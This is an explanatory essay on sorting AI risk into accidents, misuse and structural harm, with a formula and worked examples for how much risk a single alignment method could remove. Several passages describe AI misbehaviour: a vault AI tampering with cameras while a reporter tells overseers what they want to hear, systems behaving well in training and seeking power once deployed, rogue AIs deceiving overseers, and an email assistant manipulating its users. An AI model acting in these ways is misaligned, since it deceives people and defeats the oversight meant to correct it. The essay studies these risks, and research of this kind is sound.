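# Accidents, misuse and structural harm: how much AI risk could one technical solution remove?

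## The three kinds of AI risk: accidents, misuse and structural harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm on many scales, from a car crash to human extinction, and researchers who study the larger dangers disagree about where most of them come from. Many have focused on alignment, the technical problem of building an AI system that does what people intend. If someone solved that problem, how much of the risk would remain?

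How much AI risk one technical solution could remove depends on what causes the harm. A method that makes an AI system do what its builders intended can prevent harm from unintended behavior. It would not obviously stop a terrorist from using a well-behaved system to design a weapon, or stop two countries from each rushing a system into service for fear that the other will do so first. Writers on AI policy call these three sources of harm accident risk, misuse risk and structural risk. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways that the people who built or deployed it did not intend. Misuse risk is harm from people deliberately using AI for harmful ends. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that changing one person or one system would not have prevented.

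### Alignment and existential catastrophe

The word "alignment" has several meanings, some broad enough to include working out what is morally right. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a narrower one, calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment and gave a stock example of its absence, in which an AI wants the long-run future to contain many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

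The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who buys apples, thinking the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the boss wanted. A misaligned system acts against what its developers intended, rather than making an honest error.

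So an aligned AI can still do damage. It may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect, and Christiano acknowledges that it may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The definition also puts no limit on what the operator may want.

Christiano also admitted that the definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody knows quite how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and it is probably a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. The definition is still precise enough for sorting risks by cause.

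Much of the argument about AI risk concerns the worst outcomes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*, which states it in terms of intelligent life from Earth. The second part includes outcomes that nearly everyone might survive, such as a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, classes such a regime as an existential risk. It reserves "catastrophic" for harm that reaches around a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity could eventually recover. Anyone who states what share of AI risk a solution would remove has to say which kind of risk they mean, since a method might prevent most crashes and frauds but barely reduce the chance of extinction, or the reverse.

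### The older division, and what it left out

For some years, people who worried about advanced AI mostly divided its risks into two categories, misuse and accidents. Karnofsky (2016) focused mainly on these two in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy would make the subject a priority. Misuse meant that authoritarians or terrorists might get hold of an enormously powerful technology. Accidents meant that a capable system might pursue its assigned goal in harmful ways, for instance because the programmers formally specified a different goal from the one they had in mind.

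Karnofsky also listed "other risks" that would come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse, with lost jobs and worsening inequality as the main example. Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these. Karnofsky expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be less neglected. The passage on accidents also includes a worry that doesn't fit either main category very well, that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough precautions. The two-way split has lasted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, describes accident or misuse as a common way to classify AI risks by intent.

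Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, thought that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse missed a great deal. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) granted that the two categories had been useful. Its examples of misuse include fake videos for political disruption and drones that serve as mobile bombs, and its typical accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. But they argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Often the chain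 is much longer, and the earlier steps offer more chances to intervene.

### The railways of 1914

They illustrate a longer chain with the First World War. According to one prominent account, the European railway system contributed to both the outbreak and the scale of the war, although many of the decisions that led to it were defensive.

Apart from Britain, the great powers relied on huge conscript armies, so mobilising meant recalling millions of men and carrying them to the frontier with their guns, horses and fodder, which only trains could do. As The National Archives' *Timetable to mobilisation* recounts, general staffs spent years perfecting plans in which each unit left at a given hour on a given train, and the French plan alone involved nearly 3 million men and 4,278 trains. Nobody could improvise once such a plan had begun. Everybody also believed that whichever power finished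 mobilising first would strike first and might win before the other side was ready. Waiting therefore looked dangerous, and a government that mobilised to protect itself looked to its neighbours as if it was about to attack.

The trains in this story all worked as designed, and the railways had become much better at running them. A double line could carry 12 trains a day in the Franco-Prussian war of 1870 and 60 on the eve of the First World War, according to figures in Derrick's talk *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. The timetables pushed frightened governments towards war without any fault in the railways or anyone misusing them.

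Historians disagree about whether the timetables had this effect. A. J. P. Taylor made the boldest claim, that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Derrick also presents the view that conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects the idea that leaders lost control of events. On Lieber's reading, newer evidence strongly suggests that German leaders knowingly provoked the war in order to dominate the continent. Taylor himself did not blame only the timetables. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* summarises another of his books as blaming the incompetence of the Kaiser and his chancellor and the aggressive ambitions of German generals. It adds that no consensus on the war's origins has lasted long.

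Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still argue about the railways. Their general point holds either way, because it requires only that a technology can work as intended, in the hands of people who mean no harm with it, and still make a disaster more likely. But the dispute also shows that sorting a harm by cause can depend on a counterfactual. The war was a structural disaster if the timetables trapped everyone, but it was closer to misuse if Lieber is right that one government wanted a war and used its army and its railways to get one. The two accounts agree on the facts about the trains and disagree about whether different leaders in Berlin would have kept the peace.

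### Change the engineer, change the user

Each category implies a counterfactual of this sort. Zwetsloot and Dafoe show this using a distinction from social science between agency, meaning what particular people choose to do, and structure, meaning the environment and incentives around those choices. Accidents and misuse both fall under agency.

A harm was an accident if a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have made it much less likely. It was misuse if giving the malicious user other motives or incentives, or denying them access to the technology, would have done the same. When the cause is structural, replacing the engineer or the user leaves the risk about the same, because others in the same position face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow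 moving.

Structural influence runs in two directions. AI can change the environment in ways that pressure even competent, well-meaning decision-makers to make risky choices. This might happen if better surveillance exposed the hidden missiles and submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on. The environment can also change how people build and use AI. For example, career and market pressures led Uber engineers to turn off a self-driving car's emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018.

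These categories are useful for judging a proposed solution because preventing each kind of harm would require a different change. Preventing accidents would require changing how the system behaves and how carefully it is built; preventing misuse, what people want or what they can get hold of; and preventing structural harm, the incentives that many actors face together. Anyone assessing a claim that a single technical method would remove most AI risk can ask which of these the method changes.

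Intent alignment changes how the system behaves but leaves its operator's aims unchanged, so a malicious operator with an intent-aligned AI has an assistant that tries to carry out malicious aims. Structural harm can also occur when a technology does what its users intend. In 1914 the trains ran as the general staffs wanted, and making them follow the staffs' plans more closely would not have slowed mobilisation.

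A technical method could still help outside the category of risk it was designed for. It might make dangerous abilities harder to access, or make safety so cheap that nobody gains much by skimping on it. But these are claims about users and incentives, and they need evidence beyond a demonstration that the system does what its developers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe go further, arguing that technical improvements are not sufficient even against accidents while the people who build the systems are under pressure to cut corners.

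### A perspective that became a third box

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective on AI risk to complement the existing perspectives of accidents and misuse. They expected it to reveal causes behind risks that look at first like straightforward accidents or misuse. Assigning each risk to a single category and counting the categories a solution eliminates could therefore mislead. Later writers treated structure as a separate category. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper, lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories, and Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, though they warn that most real cases will be mixtures.

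In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue that structure is primarily a perspective for examining how incentives contribute to a risk, not a fixed list of risks. This perspective can apply to any risk, so they argue that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. It does make sense to ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing actors' incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

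The categories can overlap. In one of their examples, researchers publish techniques for building language models to gain reputation, and somebody then uses such a model to produce misinformation on a huge scale. The misinformation is misuse, but the structural pressure to publish helped make it possible. Other examples are neither accidents nor misuse. In some accounts of how alignment could fail, competent people with no ill intent gradually hand control to AI systems because they see no other way to remain economically and militarily competitive.

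Because of this overlap, the shares of risk that different remedies would remove can add up to more than 100 per cent. In the misinformation case, removing the incentive to publish might prevent the harm, and so might stopping the propagandist. The same harm can then count in full towards both remedies' shares.

Whittlestone and the co-author still allow writers to define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided that the writer says so and accepts a vague boundary. In the comments below the post, the co-author sounds less patient with sorting harms this way. One could call a harm an "accident" when it is mostly due to incompetence, "misuse" when it is mostly due to malice and "structural" when it is mostly due to incentives, but the co-author finds it unclear what "mostly" means and notes that the cause is often a complicated mixture. Another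 comment borrows a finer scale from the law, with three categories between intended harm and pure accident: harm that someone knew would follow as a side effect, harm that someone knew might follow, and harm that someone should have foreseen. An engineer who switches off a safety device while knowing what it is for belongs somewhere in those three categories.

The vagueness of these categories is a bigger problem for counting risks than for testing a solution. To test a solution against a particular harm, we ask whether it would have changed the system, the user or the incentives, and whether that change would have been enough to prevent the harm. We can do this without first deciding which of the three "mostly" caused it.

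## What a unified-solution claim says and how to measure its coverage

A unified solution is one technical method that its proponents say would remove many or most of the ways AI could cause catastrophe. People can mean three different things by this.

The alignment claim is that one method removes many of the ways an AI system could come to act against its developers' intentions. The total-risk claim is that the method removes most of the AI risk from all causes, including misuse and structural harm. The delegation claim is that the method produces an AI trustworthy and capable enough to solve the remaining problems for us.

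The alignment claim implies the total-risk claim only if alignment failures make up most of the risk, or if the method also changes what malicious users can do and what competing actors have reason to do. The delegation claim could be true of a method that removes little risk directly, because most of the benefit would come from what the AI did afterwards.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a trained model uses internally but doesn't include in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it matters with the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one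 whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. A predictor that correctly forecasts the doctored footage must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If people could get that information out, they could reject the sequence without understanding how it worked.

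The obvious approach is to train an add-on to the predictor, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they can follow, so the reporter has to generalise from easy cases to hard ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training methods meant to favour the direct translator and described how each might fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent.

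They call the problem "central to many aspects of alignment", which is a version of the alignment claim, but they qualify it. They describe the problem as much narrower than alignment as a whole, since it leaves aside matters such as the complexity of human values and the incentives of powerful optimisers. They also sketch a larger plan in which a solution would help people construct a reward that an AI could safely maximise. They write that even perfect execution of that plan would not eliminate existential risk from misaligned power-seeking, because the final AI might behave well in training and seek power once deployed, but they expect the same techniques to help with that problem.

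"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" claims, at its most ambitious, that a worst-case solution would make humanity significantly more likely to survive if AI progress is fast or the human response is uncoordinated. This falls well short of claiming that the solution would remove most of the risk. Honest answers are also useful to anyone, so a thief who controlled the SmartVault, the paper's example of an AI-run vault, would benefit from an accurate report on the diamond as much as its owner would.

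### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a much broader scheme. People would first write a formal specification of what a system must or must never do. An AI would then write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, a combination known as proof-carrying code. Checking such a proof is easy, even though finding one may be extremely hard, and they cite a checker for ordinary mathematics that is only 300 lines long. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the program, because even a superintelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of something false.

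Hardware would enforce the results. Chips would not run code without a valid proof, and secure devices inside drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would check compliance before each action. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs in such a world would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Other AI tools would work out what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

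They claim that this scheme would do more than solve alignment. Provably safe systems, they write, could counteract each of the risks in a survey by the Center for AI Safety, which covers bioterrorism and automated warfare as well as power-seeking AI. In their example, a terrorist group wants to spread an engineered virus. The design software would not produce the virus, the chips would not run uncertified software, the synthesisers would not make the DNA and the drones would not take off to disperse it. They say that the scheme can eliminate misuse, and even that networks of hardware-enforced contracts could completely eliminate social dilemmas, in which everyone ends up worse off because each party pursues its own interest.

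This is close to the total-risk claim, though Tegmark and Omohundro never estimate what fraction of the risk their scheme would remove. Much of the scheme's coverage depends on law, because they want global standards that require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks. The claim therefore assumes nearly universal adoption. They also concede that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government and take over the world. Mathematical proof offers little protection in that case, since the company could write the specification the system must meet.

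The specification is also a problem for preventing accidents. A full proof of safety needs a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that writing one is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier requirements, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, and leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. But their largest claims depend on broad requirements like that one, where the approach looks weaker than it does on narrow ones.

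*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a later framework by Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, makes a weaker demand. It argues that developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in each system's safety, and that such guarantees might be feasible without making the systems uncompetitive. A guarantee about each system would be valuable, but it wouldn't measure how much of the total risk would remain.

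### Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposal, by contrast, seeks safety by removing agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger lies in combining agency with great intelligence. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

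*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the central component. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. The new predictor would train on similar data, but with reports of what people wrote worded differently from statements about the world itself, such as direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the data records only that somebody wrote this. The predictor learns to assign probabilities to hypotheses according to how well they explain all the data, including why people write false things. A user can then ask whether a claim is true, whereas an ordinary model would answer as a person might. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions once people use them.

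Such a predictor could act as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that lets a harmful plan through. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among all those that score equally well on the training objective. The second is the most by which training could multiply that fraction. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply this by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that the first number is tiny because a sustained harmful plan would require many coordinated errors, and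 that the second is small because nothing in the training signal favours such errors. The bound is proven, but the arguments that the two numbers are small could turn out to be wrong for an actual system.

The guarantee covers only misalignment that arises inside the predictor, so it doesn't extend to all accident risk. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They also say their design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network could contain information that it cannot express in words.

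The 2025 proposal contains a hint of the delegation claim, since it lists helping researchers build superintelligent systems more safely as one of three uses. But giving an AI part of safety research is much less ambitious than expecting it to deal with dictators and arms races.

Bengio has explicitly rejected the total-risk claim. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technical safety is not sufficient and that the guarantee does not stop bad people from using an AI for something bad. He now thinks a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control. Press coverage can blur his position. The headline of Goldman (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, refers to a fix for AI's "biggest risks", but the article reports that Bengio does not believe a technical solution alone is enough. In his September 2026 essay on misbehaving AI agents, *Why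 are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio proposes effective governance and a different way of training as the remedy.

By late 2026 the theory was much more developed than the engineering. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting raw text into the new form but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first working version would probably be "scrappy" and not meet all the mathematical conditions. In July, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, describes a system that researchers in Montreal are still building.

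### Calculating coverage

None of these proposals includes an estimate of its coverage, the fraction of total risk it would remove. Estimating coverage requires a few probabilities and simple algebra.

Let *a* be the probability that an accident would cause an existential catastrophe within some period, say this century, if nothing else caused one first. Let *m* and *s* be the corresponding probabilities for misuse and structural harm. Suppose for now that the three are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. Humanity gets through the period only if it escapes all three, which has a probability of (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*). The total risk is therefore:

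*R* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)

Now introduce a method that prevents accidents. Its effectiveness, *e*, is the fraction of accident risk that it removes from the systems that use it. Its adoption, *q*, is the fraction of accident risk that comes from systems whose developers would use it. Accident risk falls from *a* to *a*(1 − *eq*), and total risk falls by:

*a* · *e* · *q* · (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)

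Dividing this drop by *R* gives the coverage.

Both *e* and *q* are easy to overstate. A method that eliminated misalignment would still have an effectiveness, *e*, below 1, because accidents include honest errors. Adoption, *q*, has to be weighted by how much of the risk each developer accounts for. If nine developers out of ten use a method but the tenth is so reckless that it accounts for half the accident risk, *q* is 0.5. Cost can also reduce adoption. Bengio accepted in the 80,000 Hours interview that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing bill, and a company in a close race might not pay it.

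Suppose the accident risk is 20 per cent, the misuse risk 10 per cent and the structural risk 15 per cent. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Case | Total risk | Drop in percentage points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 38.8% | – | – |
| Perfect fix for accidents, used everywhere | 23.5% | 15.3 | 39% |
| Fix with *e* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 | 30.2% | 8.6 | 22% |
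| Perfect fix, but structural risk rises to 32% | 38.8% | 0 | 0% |

On these figures, accidents are the largest single risk, but a flawless method that everybody used would still leave more than half of the total. The more realistic method, which is 80 per cent effective and has 70 per cent adoption, would remove a little over a fifth of the total.

If misuse risk is 10 per cent, structural risk is 15 per cent and "most" means more than half, a perfect, universal fix for accidents would make the total-risk claim true only if accident risk were above about 31 per cent. The imperfect fix could never make it true. It prevents just 56 per cent of accidents (0.8 × 0.7), and some of the futures it saves from accidents would go wrong in other ways, so it would cover only 43 per cent of the total even if an accidental catastrophe were otherwise certain. In general, a method that works only on accidents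 cannot have a coverage greater than *e* times *q*, however much of the risk is accidental. Someone who believes that nearly all AI risk is misalignment therefore still has to defend high values for both *e* and *q*.

### Surviving one catastrophe to face another

The perfect fix for accidents removes a 20 per cent risk, but total risk falls by only 15.3 percentage points. Out of 1,000 possible futures, accidents would cause a catastrophe in 200. The fix prevents all of these accidental catastrophes, but misuse or structural harm would still cause a catastrophe in 47 of the 200 futures, so only the other 153 avoid one.

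This is also why coverage is lower than the accident share. The three separate risks add up to 45 percentage points. Accidents account for 20 of those, or 44 per cent, whereas the coverage of a perfect fix is 39 per cent.

Demographers know this problem well, since people saved from one cause of death eventually die of another. *The Mean Unfulfilled Lifespan (MUL)*, a paper on measuring the effect of mortality shocks such as COVID-19, cites Nathan Keyfitz's observation that the gain in life expectancy from permanently eliminating a cause of death depends on how long, on average, the people saved live before they die of something else. The coverage formula leaves out this extra time. If a method prevented a catastrophe in 2035 but another followed in 2090, the formula would not count the 55 years in between.

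The gap between share and coverage is small when all the risks are small. If each of the invented risks were a tenth as large, a perfect fix for accidents would cover 44.0 per cent of the total, compared with an accident share of 44.4 per cent. The philosopher Adam Elga, discussing the same arithmetic for existential risks in general, agrees that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. The effect matters much more when the risks are high. With misuse at 50 per cent and structural harm at 60 per cent, removing a 20 per cent accident risk would only lower the total from 84 to 80 per cent.

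Adding up probabilities also treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* describes this assumption as usually reasonable, because the differences between such catastrophes tend to be small compared with what each would destroy. The main exception it gives is a future with suffering on an astronomical scale, which could be far worse than extinction. A method especially good at preventing such futures would be worth more than its coverage suggests.

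### Spillover

So far the method has not accounted for misuse or structural risk. A solution to one kind of risk can also reduce or increase another kind, and this spillover can easily be as large as the direct effect.

In the last row of the table, the perfect fix for accidents raises structural risk from 15 to 32 per cent, perhaps because governments that trust their AI systems race harder to deploy them. The chance of getting through the period is then 0.90 × 0.68, or 61.2 per cent, the same as without the fix. The imperfect fix provides a smaller gain, so a rise in structural risk to about 25 per cent would cancel it.

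Helpful spillover could matter just as much. If the perfect fix also cut misuse risk from 10 to 5 per cent, total risk would fall to about 19 per cent and coverage would rise to just over one half. Tegmark and Omohundro in effect assume very large spillover of this kind, since they expect the hardware that restrains AI systems to restrain terrorists and competing companies too. Their scheme is therefore harder to evaluate than a pure alignment method, because evidence that proof-carrying code behaves as specified helps to estimate *e*, but the effects on *m* and *s* depend on who controls the hardware and who sets the rules.

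### When the risks are correlated

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false. *Long-term survival of cancer patients compared to heart failure and stroke* notes that medical researchers make the same assumption when they study competing causes of death. It fails when the causes share a risk factor, such as smoking, which contributes to heart disease, stroke and several cancers. An AI race could be a similar shared risk factor if it led companies to skimp on testing and leave their models easy to steal, and also pushed governments into hasty military deployments.

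Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or racing. None of the three catastrophes can happen in a calm world, but each is twice as likely as before in a racing one, with probabilities of 40 per cent for accidents, 20 per cent for misuse and 30 per cent for structural harm. Averaged over both worlds, the separate risks are still 20, 10 and 15 per cent. But total risk is now 33.2 per cent, because the catastrophes tend to occur in the same worlds, and a perfect fix for accidents lowers it by only 11.2 percentage points. Coverage drops from 39 to 34 per cent because the fix is most needed in racing worlds, where something else is also most likely to go wrong.

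The separate figures hardly constrain the answer without an assumption about how the risks are related. The perfect fix would lower total risk by the full 20 points if no future contained more than one kind of catastrophe, and by nothing if every accidental catastrophe happened in a future that misuse or structural harm would have ruined anyway.

Shared causes also mean that the benefit of preventing an accident depends on how one prevents it. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, a paper on causal reasoning in public health, gives the example of a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If somebody had persuaded him never to start smoking, he might have lived a great deal longer, because his risk of heart disease and other illnesses would also have been much lower. If an unusually good chemotherapy had cured the tumour, smoking would still have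 affected his heart. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, which borrows the example, concludes that the expected gain from chemotherapy would be much smaller than from never smoking.

A technical fix for misalignment treats one result of the AI race and leaves the race going, much as chemotherapy treats a smoker's cancer but not the other harms of smoking. An agreement that slowed the race could reduce its other harms too, as never smoking does. Even if the two prevented the same number of accidents, their coverage could be very different.

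### When one catastrophe belongs in two categories

Overlap is a problem even if the probabilities are right. If a company under pressure from its rivals releases a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, entering the event under both *a* and *s* would count it twice. Entering it under only one would require an arbitrary choice that affects the result.

If five of the 20 percentage points of accident risk are of this mixed kind and a forecaster moves them to the structural column, accident risk falls to 15 per cent and structural risk rises to 20 per cent. Total risk is still 38.8 per cent, because the formula multiplies the same numbers in a different order. But the measured benefit of a perfect fix for accidents falls from 15.3 to 10.8 percentage points, and its coverage from 39 to 28 per cent. Both fall because the calculation no longer counts the mixed catastrophes as prevented,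 even though the fix would still prevent them.

Demographers make a similar calculation with cause-deleted life tables, which set deaths from one cause to zero and hold the death rates from all other causes constant. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, advises readers to treat the results as a counterfactual exercise and not as a forecast. The same caution applies to the coverage formula, which is useful for checking whether a claim is arithmetically possible and for finding which assumption the claim depends on most.

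For a forecast, it may be better to skip the categories and estimate total risk twice, once assuming the method exists and once assuming it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates accounts for adoption, spillover, correlation and overlap. It is also much harder to estimate, and saying that most AI risk comes from misalignment does not provide that estimate.

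## Later classifications and how they change the result

Several researchers have since proposed alternatives to dividing AI risk into accidents, misuse and structural harm. Some classify harms by who was accountable, others by the kind of cause or by which party meant to do wrong. The choice of categories doesn't change which catastrophes an alignment method would prevent, but it can change estimates of how much risk the method covers. People often make these estimates by finding the category that sounds most like alignment failure and judging how large it is.

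The 2018 Uber crash shows how easily an event's classification can change. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a plain accident. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers under career and market pressure had turned off its emergency brake. Anyone who blamed faulty vision would have recommended better vision, which would not have saved the victim.

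### Sorting harms by accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023), AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to build a classification without gaps. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who analyse a possible failure by drawing a tree. The root is the event they want to avoid, and each fork tests a condition. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the endpoints do too.

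Their root is any harm that AI technology causes on the scale of a whole society. From there they ask up to five questions:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or a military, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
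3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, "criminal weaponization". If they were, it is Type 6, "state weaponization".

Their real example of diffusion is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Most of the other examples are fictional. In the example of a harm that is bigger than expected, researchers generate hateful text to test a moderation tool, and the text leaks onto the internet. In the example of a harm that is worse than expected, an email assistant trained on how often people send its suggested replies learns to make them anxious about offending each other,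 because they then send more of its suggestions. In the example of willful indifference, a company harms its users in a similar way, ignores its worried employees and keeps growing.

Critch and Russell admit that covering every case doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't help anyone. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. Type 1 is also a hedge, because the other five types all depend on what the creators expected or intended, and there may be no single intention to identify when many systems with different objectives interact.

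The tree is harder to apply than it looks. Its question about intended harm concerns the technology's creators, but the discussion of criminal weaponization includes criminals who repurpose somebody else's harmless software, such as a program for piloting delivery drones. Read literally, the tree would put that case under one of the earlier types, because the drone company meant no harm.

Critch and Russell's classification has no separate category for misalignment. A takeover by a misaligned AI could be bigger than expected, worse than expected or a case of willful indifference, depending on what its developers expected. Critch and Russell note that in 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An executive who signed it and then lost control of an AI system could hardly claim to have expected no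 substantial risk, so the catastrophe would count as willful indifference, the same type as pollution that a company tolerates for profit.

They also do not propose one remedy for all six types. They discuss alignment in its usual sense, between one system and one user, mainly under harms that are worse than expected. Even there, they regard protecting society as a much more complex problem, involving at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and everybody else. They suggest countering criminals with a cryptographic technique that would scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could remove its safety checks, although it was too inefficient to be practical when they wrote. To prevent war between states, they suggest AI mediators that help negotiate treaties, but concede that this may be unlikely to succeed. These are all technical projects, but success in one would do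 little for the others.

### Rogue AI and careless organisations

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by four kinds of cause. Intentional causes lead to malicious use. Structural causes lead to an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Accidental causes lie in the organisations that build and run AI. Internal causes lie in the AI itself and produce "rogue AIs".

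The main change from the 2019 division is that accidents are now split into organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks include a weak safety culture, managers who suppress internal warnings, and the leak or theft of a model. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle disaster serve as comparisons. Rogue AIs are systems that exploit flaws in the goals people gave them, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive their overseers.

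Hendrycks and colleagues write that social and technical measures can both help with the other three sources of risk, but that rogue AI is a more technical problem, because controlling an AI more intelligent than its makers takes a greater proportion of technical effort. An alignment method is meant to solve this problem. It would do little about a laboratory that leaves its models easy to steal, so anyone who had credited it with preventing all accidents would now have to credit it with preventing only some.

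The number of catastrophes involving a rogue AI would be a poor guide to how much risk an alignment method could remove. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use. Such an agent might do the same damage as one that escaped by mistake, but an alignment method could have prevented that damage only if the person releasing the agent had chosen to use the method. Improving the method would not solve this adoption problem.

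### Sorting harms by who has bad intentions

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, uses a classification that fits the question of alignment more closely. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group together pathways to harm that call for similar countermeasures. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here a system that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. Allan Dafoe, who helped to introduce the structural perspective in 2019, is one of the authors. They define four areas:

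- Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, when the AI did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, which nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

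Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, which is the user in the first case and the AI in the second. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural harms result from incentives and culture.

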